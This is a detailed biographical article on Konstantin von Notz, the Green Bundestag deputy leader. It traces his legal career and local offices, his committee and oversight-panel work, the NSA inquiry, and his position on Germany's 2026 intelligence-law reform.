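# Konstantin von Notz: lawyer, Green member of the Bundestag and digital-policy politician

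## Legal training, law practice and local politics in Schleswig-Holstein

Konstantin von Notz, born on 21 January 1971 in Mölln, a small town east of Hamburg, is a German lawyer and Alliance 90/The Greens politician. He has sat in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, since 27 October 2009, through five terms, according to KrimDok's *Notz, Konstantin von 1971-*, a record that libraries use to identify authors. He has been a deputy leader of the Green parliamentary group since December 2013. He also belongs to the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, a small Bundestag body that meets in secret to monitor the federal intelligence services. His main subjects are home affairs, digital rights and the control of those services. He came to them through legal training, a thesis on church law, a law practice in Mölln and a series of party posts in Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state.

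### How candidates reach the Bundestag

Germans normally elect the Bundestag every four years. Each party's members form a parliamentary group (*Fraktion*), which elects its own leaders and spokespersons. The Green group has five deputy leaders, each of whom coordinates a policy area. When a leadership post falls vacant mid-term, the group votes again. After it did so in November 2026, members from eastern Germany were angry that the executive no longer included any of them, as Schulze (2026) reported in *Ärger über Fraktionsvorstand der Grünen*.

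Each voter has two votes. The first goes to a candidate in one of 299 constituencies, where whoever gets the most votes wins. The second goes to a party and decides its share of the seats. *Zeit für Grün*, a 2021 campaign paper by the local Greens in von Notz's constituency, gives the example that a party with 30 per cent of the second votes should supply 30 per cent of the members. Constituency winners take their seats first. The party's remaining seats go to its state lists, as Statistische Bibliothek (2009) explained in an election booklet for Saxony-Anhalt. Each list ranks the party's candidates in one federal state, and candidates receive seats in that order.

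In 2021, von Notz entered the Bundestag from fourth place on the Greens' list in Schleswig-Holstein. *Elected candidates by Land lists (party resignations unconsidered)*, published by the Bundeswahlleiterin (federal returning officer), shows that the party's list seats went to places one, three, four, five and six. Robert Habeck, then co-leader of the party, was second on the list but did not need a list seat because he had won constituency 1 with 28.1 per cent.

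The Bundestag changed the electoral rules before the 2025 election. It now has a fixed 630 seats, and a constituency winner enters only if the party's second votes cover the seat. The change made little difference to von Notz, because he stands in a constituency that the Greens have never won. Under either set of rules, his place on the party list determines whether he gets a seat.

### From Heidelberg to a law practice in Mölln

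Law students in Germany finish university with a first state examination. They then complete a two-year paid traineeship (*Referendariat*) in courts, a prosecutor's office, a public authority and a law firm, followed by a second state examination. Anyone who passes both is a fully qualified lawyer (*Volljurist*) and has the training required to become a judge, prosecutor or attorney. Practising as an attorney (*Rechtsanwalt*) also requires admission from the regional bar, but there is no separate bar examination.

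Von Notz went to school in Frankfurt am Main until 1991. In 1991 and 1992 he did his civilian service, the alternative to military service for conscientious objectors, at the travellers' aid mission in Frankfurt's main station. He studied law at Heidelberg from 1993 and passed the first state examination in 1998. He then worked on his doctoral thesis, and between 2001 and 2004 he did his legal traineeship and took the second state examination. From 2004 he practised as an attorney in Mölln. These dates come from the Deutscher Bundestag's official biography, *Dr. Konstantin von Notz, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen* (April 2010).

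Heidelberg accepted his dissertation, *Lebensführungspflichten im evangelischen Kirchenrecht* (roughly, "Duties concerning the conduct of life in Protestant church law"), in 2002. Lang published the 320-page book in 2003 as the tenth volume of a series on the law of church and state. The year 2002 falls within his traineeship, while the Bundestag places the thesis before it. Both can be correct, because a candidate can write a thesis before starting the traineeship and complete the doctoral procedure later. German universities generally require publication before they confer the title.

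Librarians filed von Notz's book under church labour law, manner of living, legal duty and the legal status of church employees. The field exists because the German constitution lets religious communities run their own affairs within the limits of the law that applies to everyone. The Protestant and Catholic churches, with their hospitals, nurseries and welfare organisations, are among the country's largest employers. They have used this freedom to demand more of their staff than an ordinary employer could, including church membership for many posts and, for some, a private life in keeping with church teaching. In 1985 the Federal Constitutional Court instructed labour courts to start from the churches' own standards when judging dismissals for breaching these duties, and that ruling was still the leading authority when von Notz was writing. It is hard to establish how far he thought the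 duties should reach, because the German National Library has put only the table of contents online and the catalogue entries do not summarise his argument. Church affairs later formed part of his work for the Green group.

Little is on record about the law practice beyond its location and starting date. In April 2010, in the declarations required of Bundestag members, he gave "attorney, Mölln" as his occupation before entering parliament, and the biography still listed him as practising "to the present". But his published declarations listed no paid work alongside the mandate, which suggests that the practice brought in little or nothing by then.

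His later job descriptions also suggest that he may have stopped practising. The 2021 campaign paper describes him as a *Rechtsanwalt*. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Lists for individual Länder of parties*, the official candidate lists for the 2025 election, describes him as a *Volljurist*, but uses *Rechtsanwalt* for Johann Wadephul of the Christian Democrats (CDU) and Wolfgang Kubicki of the Free Democrats, who stood in the same state. This is weak evidence, because a *Volljurist* can also hold a bar admission.

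### Party offices and the Mölln town council

There are fewer sources for checking von Notz's party posts. One of the two main ones is his Bundestag biography, and the Bundestag notes on members' biographies, such as Daniel Baldy's, that the details are based on the members' own statements. The other is Deutsche Telekom's *Vita*, an undated profile that must be from August 2015 or later because it mentions a prize he received that month. Von Notz had sat on the company's data protection advisory board, so this profile is probably based on his own account too. Agreement between the two is therefore weak confirmation. Their disagreements are more useful, though most turn out to be only apparent.

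Both sources give 1995 as the year he joined the Greens, and Deutsche Telekom adds that he did so in Heidelberg, where he was a student. In 2002 he became spokesperson of the Schleswig-Holstein Greens' working group on democracy and law, one of the standing groups in which party members prepare policy. He also stood for the Bundestag for the first time that year, in constituency 10, Herzogtum Lauenburg – Stormarn-Süd, while still a legal trainee.

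According to Deutsche Telekom's profile, von Notz joined the Greens' Herzogtum Lauenburg district association only in 2004, after moving to Schleswig-Holstein. This seems to conflict with his 2002 candidacy in the constituency, but the same profile confirms that he ran there from 2002. German law does not require candidates to live in their constituency, and a party can nominate someone from outside the local association. He most likely stood in 2002 as a member registered elsewhere and transferred his membership in 2004, when he began to practise law in Mölln.

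He also joined the Mölln town council in 2004. He most likely took over a seat that another Green had vacated, since Schleswig-Holstein held its local elections in 2003 and 2008, although Deutsche Telekom says he was elected. He led the council's Green group until 2009, when he entered the Bundestag, and kept his council seat alongside his federal one. During the 2021 campaign, local Greens still presented him as a councillor in office since 2004.

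From 2005 von Notz sat on the state party council, which helps to steer the Schleswig-Holstein Greens between conferences. In 2007 he became a spokesperson (the Greens' usual title for a chair) of the district association. The association was not large, with just under 400 members in 11 local branches even in 2021, after years of growth for the party nationally. Outside the party, he belonged to the German section of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International.

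Von Notz's only municipal office beyond his council seat was that of "vice mayor" of Mölln, which he had held since June 2013, according to Deutsche Telekom. The town has a full-time mayor and several honorary deputies, whom the council elects from among its members for the length of its term. The date is consistent with this, since local elections had taken place that May. *Feierliche Ehrungsveranstaltung der Stadt Mölln* (Herzogtum direkt, 2024), which covers the town's ceremony honouring Sven Michelsen, reports that Michelsen was first deputy without a break from 1998 to 2023. Von Notz must therefore have been second or third deputy. Other councillors named in the article also held those posts at various times.

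He is probably no longer a deputy mayor. No source dated after the Telekom profile confirms that he is, and there have been two council elections, in 2018 and 2023, since his first term in the post. The 2021 campaign paper is the best evidence that he had left it. The paper lists his offices for voters in and around Mölln, including a substitute's seat on a Bundestag inquiry committee, but doesn't mention the deputy mayor's post, which a candidate appealing to local voters would hardly have left out. He had probably given up the post by then, perhaps at the 2018 election.

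### From constituency candidate to state list

Von Notz ran for the Bundestag in constituency 10 in 2002 and 2005 but did not win a seat either time. In 2009 he ran there again and was also the Schleswig-Holstein Greens' lead candidate for the federal election. He entered the Bundestag through the lead candidacy.

Norbert Brackmann of the CDU won the constituency. *Abgeordnete des 17. Deutschen Bundestages*, the Bundestag's overview of the members elected that year, lists three Greens elected from the Schleswig-Holstein list: Ingrid Nestle, von Notz and Valerie Wilms. Other parties' members are not in alphabetical order, so the overview evidently follows the order of the lists, and von Notz was second. He could still be called lead candidate, because the Greens' women's statute reserves the odd-numbered places for women, which normally makes second the highest place a man can take, and the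 party often campaigns with a woman and a man at the top together. A good list place mattered all the more because the Greens won only one constituency in Germany that year, in Berlin.

Even so, he ran again in constituency 10 in 2013, 2021 and 2025. It covers nearly all of the Herzogtum Lauenburg district and the southern part of neighbouring Stormarn, where many people commute to Hamburg. In his 2021 letter to voters, he put public transport and road links for commuters, cycle paths, fast internet and livelier town centres well before home affairs. He told them that he had grown up in a big city and had deliberately chosen to live in the area where he had spent many childhood summers. He also asked for both their votes, although his own seat depended on the second vote.

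By then he had slipped down the party's list, from second place in 2009 to fourth in 2021. He was fourth again in 2025, behind Luise Amtsberg, Habeck and Denise Loop. Habeck, the party's candidate for chancellor that year, was second. Fourth place was enough to win von Notz a seat both times.

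## Offices and committee posts in the Bundestag since 2009

Von Notz's party has governed in only one of his five terms. He has therefore spent most of his time in parliament in opposition, asking questions that ministers must answer and proposing motions that the majority usually rejects. He was a spokesperson for the Green group in his first term and has been a deputy leader of the group ever since.

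The group also sends its members to the Bundestag's committees, which go through bills in detail before the whole chamber votes. Deputy committee members vote only in place of an absent full member.

| Term | Greens | Post in the group | Main committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–13 | Opposition, 68 seats | Spokesperson on home affairs and digital policy | Home affairs (full), legal affairs (deputy) |
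| 2013–17 | Opposition, 63 seats | Deputy leader from December 2013, digital-policy spokesperson | Digital Agenda, NSA inquiry |
| 2017–21 | Opposition, 67 seats | Deputy leader | Parliamentary Oversight Panel, committee on constitutional judges |
| 2021–25 | Government, 118 seats | Deputy leader | Parliamentary Oversight Panel (chair), digital affairs (deputy) |
| Since 2025 | Opposition, 85 seats | Deputy leader | Home affairs (full), Parliamentary Oversight Panel (full), law and consumer protection (deputy) |

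### Spokesperson, 2009–13

When von Notz joined the Bundestag in 2009, the Greens were its smallest group and sat in opposition to a coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats. He became the group's spokesperson on home affairs and digital policy. A spokesperson leads the drafting of the group's position and presents it in debates and to the press. One of the most useful tools in opposition is the minor interpellation (*Kleine Anfrage*), a list of written questions from a parliamentary group to the government. Ministers normally have two weeks to reply, and the Bundestag publishes the answers.

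His committee seats matched these subjects. He was a full member of the home affairs committee, which deals with the police and the domestic intelligence service, and a deputy member of the legal affairs committee, whose remit includes criminal procedure. Both committees deal with surveillance law, because police powers to prevent crime and powers to investigate it are in different statutes.

Deutsche Telekom also lists von Notz as a deputy member of the subcommittee on new media and a member of the information technology commission of the Council of Elders, the body of senior members that organises the Bundestag's business. The commission deals with parliament's computers and networks. He led the Green members of the study commission on the internet and digital society.

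### Deputy leader from December 2013

After the 2013 election the Greens chose Katrin Göring-Eckardt and Anton Hofreiter as group leaders, and that December they elected von Notz as a deputy leader. He became coordinator of the group's Working Group III, which covered a much wider area than his previous role, including law, consumer protection, migration and asylum, equal opportunities, sport and church affairs as well as home affairs, data protection and digital policy. He remained digital-policy spokesperson.

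*Für Klima. Für Fortschritt. Für Frauen. Für euch*, an undated brochure from after August 2025 on how the Green group (Grüne Bundestagsfraktion) works, gives the best description of a deputy leader's job. The group has a working group for each Bundestag committee, made up of the full members of that committee. These working groups draft motions and bills and propose speakers for debates. A deputy leader's policy area includes several of them.

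Deputy leaders also sit on the group's twelve-member executive, alongside the two leaders, the Greens' vice-president of the Bundestag and four parliamentary secretaries, who organise the daily business. The executive meets on the Monday of each sitting week. Most working groups meet on Tuesday morning, and that afternoon the whole group decides which initiatives to adopt and who will speak. A deputy leader cannot commit the group alone, but the executive proposes the agenda for the whole group's Tuesday meeting, represents the group in public, and decides on money and staff.

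The group elects its executive to two-year terms. If it has done so since 2013, von Notz has had to win re-election to his post about half a dozen times.

His promotion came when the opposition was unusually weak. Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had formed a grand coalition, leaving the Greens and the Left in opposition with 127 of 631 seats, less than the quarter needed to force an inquiry committee. In April 2014 the Bundestag lowered the threshold to 120 members for the rest of the term. By then it had set up the inquiry into surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), on which von Notz was the Greens' lead member.

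He was also the Greens' lead member on the Digital Agenda committee, a standing committee that the Bundestag created in 2014. It covered his main subject, digital policy, but had little power at first because other committees kept the lead on digital bills. A bill's lead committee writes the recommendation on which the chamber votes, while other committees only give opinions.

### A vote on constitutional judges, 2017–21

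After the 2017 election, the Greens held exploratory coalition talks with the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, but the Free Democrats walked out. The grand coalition continued, and the Greens stayed in opposition. Von Notz remained a deputy leader, while Tabea Rößner became the spokesperson on internet policy. From 2018 he also sat on the Parliamentary Oversight Panel.

In the same term he joined the Bundestag's committee for the election of judges to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Bundestag chooses half of the court's sixteen judges, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, chooses the other half. Until 2015 the twelve-member committee elected the Bundestag's half itself. Since then it has nominated candidates, each by at least eight votes, and the whole Bundestag has elected them by secret ballot. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the votes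 of a majority of all members.

An opposition member had some influence on this committee. The grand coalition held 399 of 709 seats, or 56 per cent, well short of the two-thirds needed to fill a seat on the court without votes from other groups. The committee's members must keep its discussions confidential, so it is hard to tell what part von Notz played in any nomination. The Green group's current brochure does not list this committee among his posts.

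### The coalition talks of 2021

The Greens won 118 seats in the September 2021 election and could enter government with the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats. In an interview taz published four days after the vote, von Notz called an alliance with the Free Democrats on home affairs and law a "Riesenchance", a huge opportunity. The Greens and Free Democrats disagreed about taxes and spending but were close on civil liberties. In June 2021, both had voted against a grand coalition law that allowed all the intelligence services to use spyware to read messages before encryption.

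Twenty-two working groups then negotiated the coalition agreement. Von Notz led the Green delegation in the group on home security and civil rights. His counterparts were Christine Lambrecht, then justice minister, for the Social Democrats and Wolfgang Kubicki for the Free Democrats.

The three parties presented their agreement in November 2021. On his subjects it included these commitments:

- **Security laws:** an independent evaluation by the end of 2023, together with an overall account of the state's surveillance powers. A permanent expert commission would advise on new laws.
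- **Communications data:** storage only where there was a specific reason and a judge had ordered it, in place of the blanket retention of everyone's data.
- **Cameras and spyware:** no blanket video surveillance and no biometric recognition for surveillance purposes. The federal police would get no power to use spyware.
- **Oversight:** an independent commissioner for the federal police forces and stronger parliamentary control of the intelligence services.

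This was much closer to what the Greens and the Free Democrats had demanded in opposition than to the grand coalition's policy. It cannot be treated as von Notz's personal achievement, because the talks were confidential, both parties wanted similar things, and the party leaders had to approve the result.

The Greens did not get the ministries responsible for the coalition agreement's plans on policing, data retention and digital policy. The Social Democrat Nancy Faeser became interior minister, and Free Democrats took the justice ministry and the ministry for transport and digital affairs. Von Notz stayed in parliament, where he could press for the agreement and negotiate changes to bills, but ministries run by other parties drafted them. Some of the plans became law, including the creation of a federal police commissioner, a post the Bundestag first filled in March 2024. The coalition never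 passed its replacement for blanket data retention, and it broke up in November 2024. The Greens stayed in a minority government with the Social Democrats until May 2025.

Von Notz's part in digital policy also became less direct in this term. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), an extract from the minutes of the digital committee's meeting on 8 November, lists five Greens as full members and von Notz as one of five deputies. The committee had gained influence since his time on the Digital Agenda committee. At this meeting it was the lead committee for a motion from the Left on artificial intelligence, while the legal affairs committee only advised.

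Opponents could also use the agreement against the Greens. At the meeting, Petra Sitte of the Left argued that the government was breaking it by accepting retrospective facial recognition in the European Union's planned AI law. Rößner, who spoke for the Greens, answered that her party wanted a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, but she rejected the motion, mainly because it would have classed all general-purpose AI models as high-risk.

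### Coordinator without the digital portfolio, since 2025

The Greens returned to opposition in May 2025, when Christian Democrats and Social Democrats formed a government. Von Notz coordinates one of the parliamentary group's policy areas. In the previous term, according to the Grüne Bundestagsfraktion's *Stronger than ever*, it was the third area and was called "Democracy and a Diverse Society". Its name now also includes "freedom". The area has six working groups, which cover home affairs, law and consumer protection, digital affairs and state modernisation, petitions, sport and volunteering, and parliamentary procedure. It also covers migration and religious policy.

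Other members are the spokespersons for the fields von Notz once covered: Marcel Emmerich for home affairs, Helge Limburg for legal policy, and Rebecca Lenhard, an IT consultant from Nuremberg, for digital affairs and state modernisation. Lenhard is a full member of the digital committee, on which von Notz no longer has a seat, even as a deputy.

A digital bill goes first to Lenhard and the other Greens on the digital committee, who work out the group's position and argue for it there. Von Notz coordinates that position with those of the other working groups in his area and represents the area in the group's executive. His role matters most where subjects overlap, as with a bill on police software, which concerns home affairs, law and digital policy. He is also one of six Green full members of the home affairs committee.

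The executive's by-election of 23 November 2026 did not affect his post, because the deputy leaders' posts were not up for election. Schulze reported that the vacancy arose because Claudia Müller, one of the parliamentary secretaries, had left to become environment minister in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Terms last two years, so the next regular vote should come in 2027.

### Election results and citizens' questions

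Norbert Brackmann won von Notz's constituency for the CDU in 2009 and held it until the Social Democrat Nina Scheer took it in 2021. Henri Schmidt won it back for the CDU in 2025.

Von Notz's fourth place on the state list comfortably secured him a seat in 2021, but in 2025 it was probably the lowest place to win one. The Grüne Bundestagsfraktion lists four members from Schleswig-Holstein after Robert Habeck gave up his seat in August 2025. The next candidate on the list fills such a vacancy, so the party must have won four seats in the state.

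Scheer and Schmidt also sit in the current Bundestag, so voters in the constituency can turn to three members, for example by asking them public questions on the website abgeordnetenwatch. In the site's *antwortranking 2026* (2026), von Notz had answered all 41 questions put to him, which earned him the top grade and a shared 27th place. Schmidt had answered all 34 of his and Scheer all 25.

More than 300 members had a perfect reply record. The ranking orders them by the number of questions they received, so von Notz's place mainly reflects how many people wrote to him. Among Greens with a perfect record, only the group leader Katharina Dröge received more questions, with 148. The ranking does not assess the quality of the replies.

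### Posts outside parliament

Von Notz's best-documented outside post was his seat on Deutsche Telekom's data privacy advisory board from 2009 to 2013. The company set up the board after scandals in 2008 over stolen customer data and spying on journalists' phone records. In April 2010 the Bundestag listed the seat among his functions in companies, without an income bracket. Members then had to publish brackets only for income above 1,000 euros a month or 10,000 euros a year, so any payment was below those thresholds. The seat still had to be public because he was working on laws that affected the company.

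Von Notz also joined the members' assembly of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, and the board of trustees of Liquid Democracy, a Berlin association that develops software for online participation. Until 2013 he chaired the advisory board of Zukunftsforum Öffentliche Sicherheit, a forum on public security. He has also served on the advisory board of Stiftung Datenschutz, the federal data protection foundation, and as a trustee of the Otto von Bismarck Foundation, which is based in Friedrichsruh, in his constituency.

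Despite the wording of the 2025 candidate list, he may also have kept his admission to the bar. The Green group's later brochure again gives his occupation as *Rechtsanwalt* (lawyer).

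## Parliamentary oversight of the intelligence services

Germany has three federal intelligence services. The Federal Intelligence Service (BND) works on foreign matters, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV) deals with extremism, terrorism and espionage at home, and a smaller service protects the armed forces from spies and extremists. Von Notz got to know them on the NSA inquiry committee, which questioned many of its witnesses in public. Since 2018 he has monitored them on the Parliamentary Oversight Panel. Much less is known about this work than about his time on the committee, because he may not discuss the panel's proceedings.

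### How the panel works

At the start of each term, the Bundestag decides how many seats the panel will have and elects its own members to fill them. The parliamentary groups nominate candidates, but no group has a right to a seat. A candidate needs a majority of all Bundestag members, currently 316 of 630. The rule is meant to ensure that people who see state secrets have the confidence of the whole chamber, but it also lets a governing majority keep an opposition party out.

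The government must tell the panel about the services' general activities and about particularly important events. Members can demand files, question staff and visit the services' offices, though the government may withhold some material, for example to protect a source. Any single member can call a meeting.

Panel members may not disclose what they learn, even to colleagues in their own parliamentary group or after they leave the panel. A leak could expose an informant or discourage a foreign service from sharing information. The panel can publish its assessment of a particular event only if two-thirds of the members present agree. Once a year it questions the heads of the three services in public.

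The panel does not approve individual operations. To intercept someone's post or calls in Germany, a service traditionally needed the consent of the G 10 Commission, named after Article 10 of the constitution, which protects the privacy of letters and telecommunications. The panel appoints the commission's members, who serve part-time and take no instructions. Since 2022 the Independent Control Council, a federal authority that includes former senior judges elected by the panel, has checked the BND's technical surveillance of foreigners abroad.

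### The NSA inquiry, 2014–17

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began to reveal how the agency and its partners collected communications around the world. In March 2014 all parliamentary groups in the Bundestag voted to set up a committee of inquiry into how far the United States, Britain and their closest allies had spied on people in Germany, and what German agencies had known or contributed. Von Notz and Martina Renner of the Left were the only opposition members on the eight-member committee.

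The first dispute was over Snowden. The committee agreed in May 2014 to question him, but he was living in Moscow and would have needed protection from extradition to testify in Berlin. The government refused to let him come, saying a visit would damage relations with the United States. The committee's majority proposed to question him by video or in Moscow. The Greens and the Left considered this useless because he could hardly speak freely while he depended on Russia for asylum.

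The two opposition groups went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected their complaint on procedural grounds in December 2014 and referred them to the Federal Court of Justice. A judge there ruled in their favour in November 2016, but a full panel of the court overturned the decision a few months later. Von Notz and Renner made up a quarter of the committee, which would normally be enough to insist on evidence. The court held that they also had to represent a quarter of the Bundestag. Their two groups were too small for that, and the committee never heard Snowden.

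The second dispute was over "selectors", search terms such as phone numbers and email addresses that a service uses to pick messages out of a data stream. The NSA had supplied the BND with large numbers of them for use at a listening station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had found tens of thousands directed against European targets or German interests. Von Notz and Renner wanted to see the list. The government instead had a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, inspect it and report to the committee.

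The Greens and the Left sued again and lost. In October 2016 the Constitutional Court accepted that the committee had a right to evidence, but gave more weight to the government's cooperation with foreign services, which might suffer if it handed over the list without American consent. The committee had to rely on Graulich's account of evidence its members could not check. Von Notz learned from both defeats how little a small opposition could enforce, even on a committee designed to give minorities rights.

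The inquiry ended in June 2017. The coalition majority found failings at the BND but no proof of mass surveillance of Germans. In a separate opinion, the Greens and the Left concluded that the BND had taken part in mass surveillance and broken the law, and that the Chancellery, which supervises the BND, had failed to control it.

The Constitutional Court later agreed with some of their legal criticism. In 2016 the grand coalition had passed a new BND law that gave much of the surveillance abroad a legal basis. In May 2020 the court ruled the law unconstitutional because the state must also respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. It demanded independent, court-like oversight, which led to the creation of the Independent Control Council.

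### Chair of the panel

The Bundestag elected von Notz to the panel in January 2018. He became its chair no earlier than March 2022 and held the post until the panel's next election in June 2025. His chairmanship is usually dated to the whole 2021–25 term, but the old panel stays in office until the new Bundestag elects another, which it did only in March 2022. He is now vice-chair under Marc Henrichmann of the CDU.

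During his chairmanship the traffic-light coalition passed the first part of a planned reform of intelligence law. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2023) describes the purpose of this part as bringing the rules on passing data from the services to other authorities into line with constitutional case law. A second, much larger part never reached the Bundestag. The coalition broke up before a draft became public, as the Berlin technology think tank interface notes in *Impulse für die Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts in 2026*.

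In an interview with Aden and Dingeldey in November 2024, just after the coalition's collapse, von Notz considered oversight markedly better than at the time of Snowden's disclosures. The interview, *Wie steht es um die parlamentarische Kontrolle von Nachrichtendiensten*, appeared in a journal of the Humanist Union, a civil-rights organisation. He said the panel had gained a substantial staff and now met weekly for several hours. It mostly examined past events and looked for structural problems, because supervising current operations was the government's job.

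Von Notz was less satisfied with the division of oversight among the panel, the G 10 Commission, the Control Council and the federal data protection commissioner, which he called "relatively complicated". A month earlier, the Constitutional Court had ruled that part of the BND's surveillance of communications between Germany and other countries was unconstitutional. He thought parliament could easily make the required changes, but said the G 10 Commission could not continue in its existing form.

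He acknowledged that oversight gave the services a lot of work, but he called lawful control a condition of their operating at all and argued that they earned public trust by being open with their overseers. His view is partly a judgement on his own work, and secrecy makes it hard to check. The extra staff and more frequent meetings let the panel do more, but they don't show how much it found out.

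### Should the BfV exist?

The Humanist Union wants to abolish the BfV and set out its case in a 2013 memorandum with two other civil-rights groups. It argues that the police and courts should deal with violence, and that a democratic state should not monitor people for lawful political opinions. Aden and Dingeldey added that secret services are undemocratic by nature, because they could hardly remain secret if the public controlled them.

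Von Notz answered that someone would have to do the BfV's work, and that the police were badly placed to do it because they may act only on a crime or an imminent one. He said they could stop a saboteur planning an arson attack only when he was about to throw the petrol bomb. He called that naive at a time when incendiary parcels were turning up in air freight.

The example overstates his case. German criminal law already covers some plots at an early stage. Two people who agree to commit arson, for instance, can be prosecuted before they buy the petrol. But the police need some indication of a crime or danger to start from, and they are less suited to following a foreign state's agents for months while their intentions are still unclear.

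He also pointed out that people who want to ban the far-right AfD rely on the BfV's findings about it, and asked whether the Humanist Union would decide who was hostile to the constitution. The interviewers replied that independent organisations could make such assessments, and cited a 2023 study of the AfD by the German Institute for Human Rights. Such a study can draw on speeches and party programmes, but not on intercepted messages or informants. The Humanist Union considers this an advantage, but von Notz would see it as a gap.

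### The only opposition member

The new Bundestag elected its panel on 26 June 2025. It created nine seats but filled only six, five of them with members of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD. Both AfD candidates and Heidi Reichinnek, co-leader of the Left's parliamentary group, failed to win election. Von Notz was the only opposition member elected, although the AfD, the Greens and the Left together hold 299 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag.

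The Left later proposed Clara Bünger, its home affairs spokeswoman, and the CDU/CSU rejected her as well. Von Notz criticised the rejection. The CDU/CSU objected to the Left as a party as much as to its candidates. The CDU has ruled out coalitions and similar cooperation with the Left since a 2018 party resolution, and many of its members do not want to entrust the services' secrets to a party that would abolish the BfV.

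But the CDU/CSU had previously worked with the Left on the panel. André Hahn of the Left was a member for years and chaired it in 2015, when the CDU/CSU was also in government. The Left wanted to abolish the BfV then too.

A lone opposition member can call meetings and ask questions, but needs support from the governing parties to get the majority required for an investigation or the two-thirds majority required to publish an assessment.

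### The 2026 reform of intelligence law

The governing parties took up the reform that the previous coalition had left unfinished. Part of it was unavoidable because the Constitutional Court had given the BND until the end of 2026 to correct its rules on communications between Germany and other countries. Earlier rulings on the domestic intelligence laws of Bavaria and Hesse also required changes. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights group that had coordinated those cases, noted that the draft completely rewrote the laws governing the BfV and the BND.

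The interior ministry published its draft in July 2026. Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German section of Reporters Without Borders, complained that organisations had ten days to comment on 707 pages.

#### New powers

Until now the services have mainly collected information and left action to others, but the reform lets them intervene. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), the BfV may disable weapons or explosives, block or divert data during a cyberattack, delete or falsify data held for an attack, and feed false information to those involved. It may secretly enter homes under strict conditions and with prior approval, and search computers remotely.

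The BND may break into attackers' computer systems and disable hackers' servers. It may also secretly enter homes in Germany if there is a specific danger to an especially important interest. According to abgeordnetenwatch's *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, the BND may keep the content of certain communications for up to six months and data on who contacted whom for up to twelve.

Both services get rules for using artificial intelligence. The BfV may use AI to analyse data and to compare a person's picture with images on the internet, a technique that also features in disputes over police powers. Such software can combine scattered records into a detailed profile of someone's life. In a paper on automated analysis by the services, interface warned that anyone can buy location data on millions of people in Germany, and that intelligence services use such data. With more bought or collected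 data, a service can use the software to learn more about people who are not under suspicion.

Three days after the vote, the law professor Johannes Buchheim and his co-author Paul Harnisch criticised these provisions in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* (2026). They argued that lawmakers had used a sense of urgency to set aside established requirements for responsible state decision-making. They also objected that the law restrains the two services differently, although the BfV is the one that needs stricter control.

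#### Dobrindt's case and the constitutional problem

Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party, argued that Germany had become a target for espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks intended to destabilise it. In the first debate, on 24 September, he said the BfV should be able to defuse or swap the explosives if it discovered a planned bombing, as Hausding (2026) reported in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*. He said the services would become "real secret services" and equal partners for their European counterparts.

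The government also wanted to rely less on foreign tips, which had helped to prevent several attacks in Germany. Von Notz had been sceptical of that argument in 2024, pointing out that intelligence services routinely share information, so a tip from abroad was not necessarily a sign of German weakness.

Critics saw a threat to the separation of police and intelligence services, a principle West Germany adopted after the Nazi dictatorship. The services may start watching people earlier than the police can, but have not had police powers to act on what they learn. In its 2022 ruling on Bavaria's law, the Constitutional Court cited this lack of police powers as a reason for allowing the services lower thresholds for surveillance. Giving a service the power to intervene weakens that reason. Sonja Eichwede of the SPD answered that the separation remained, because the BfV could act only where the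 police could not.

In 2024 von Notz defended the German services as democratic, saying that they carried out no operations of the kind that French, British and American services did and so intruded less on people's rights. Two years later he supported operational powers for the BND. In *Nachrichten-Dienst, Geheim-Polizei, Hilfs-Streitkraft?*, the police law scholar Markus Thiel (2026) described such powers as far more than modernisation and called them a fundamental change in what the BND is for.

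#### Von Notz's position and the Green vote

Von Notz never disputed the need for reform. In August he told Schwedhelm (2026), in *Konstantin von Notz über BND-Reform*, that the law predated the digital age, but he warned against simply copying other countries. In the September debate he said the BND needed new powers. He also called on Dobrindt to scale back his "excessive plans" for intelligence work inside Germany.

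He kept to this distinction on 13 November, when the Bundestag passed the bill. He called it a good day for the country's security, said the reform was overdue and, according to Bundestäglich's *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), fully acknowledged that the coalition had achieved a great deal. He said the Greens supported the new BND law and oversight by the Control Council but rejected the BfV law. He objected mainly that it allowed biometric searches of the internet without meaningful thresholds, the use of minors as informants, and overly broad transfers of data to private parties. He predicted serious trouble for the coalition at the Constitutional Court.

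Most Greens abstained because both laws were in the same bill. The Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) records 308 votes in favour, 190 against and 71 abstentions. Of the Greens, 69 abstained, two voted against and 14 did not vote. The bill would have passed even if everyone who abstained had voted against it.

The Greens abstained, while the Left voted against. Bünger accused Dobrindt of building AI mass surveillance and a new secret police. Outside parliament, the Humanist Union called for the whole package to be rejected (Kurz 2026, *„Verfassungswidrig und gefährlich“*). The federal data protection commissioner had also considered the July draft disproportionate (Leisegang 2026, *„Ein erheblicher Überwachungsdruck für die Gesellschaft“*). Von Notz shared much of the criticism of the domestic powers but did not think it outweighed the case for a stronger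 BND.

#### Late changes

The CDU/CSU and SPD agreed on nearly 100 pages of amendments only days before the vote. Leisegang and Biselli (2026) published and analysed them in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* for the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org. Some restricted the new powers. The BfV could no longer tap into all the federal police's cameras at once, only particular ones, and got no access to the police's own facial recognition. The coalition also improved protection for people with a professional duty of confidentiality and required a check before the BND entered a home, though Leisegang and Biselli expected that check to achieve little.

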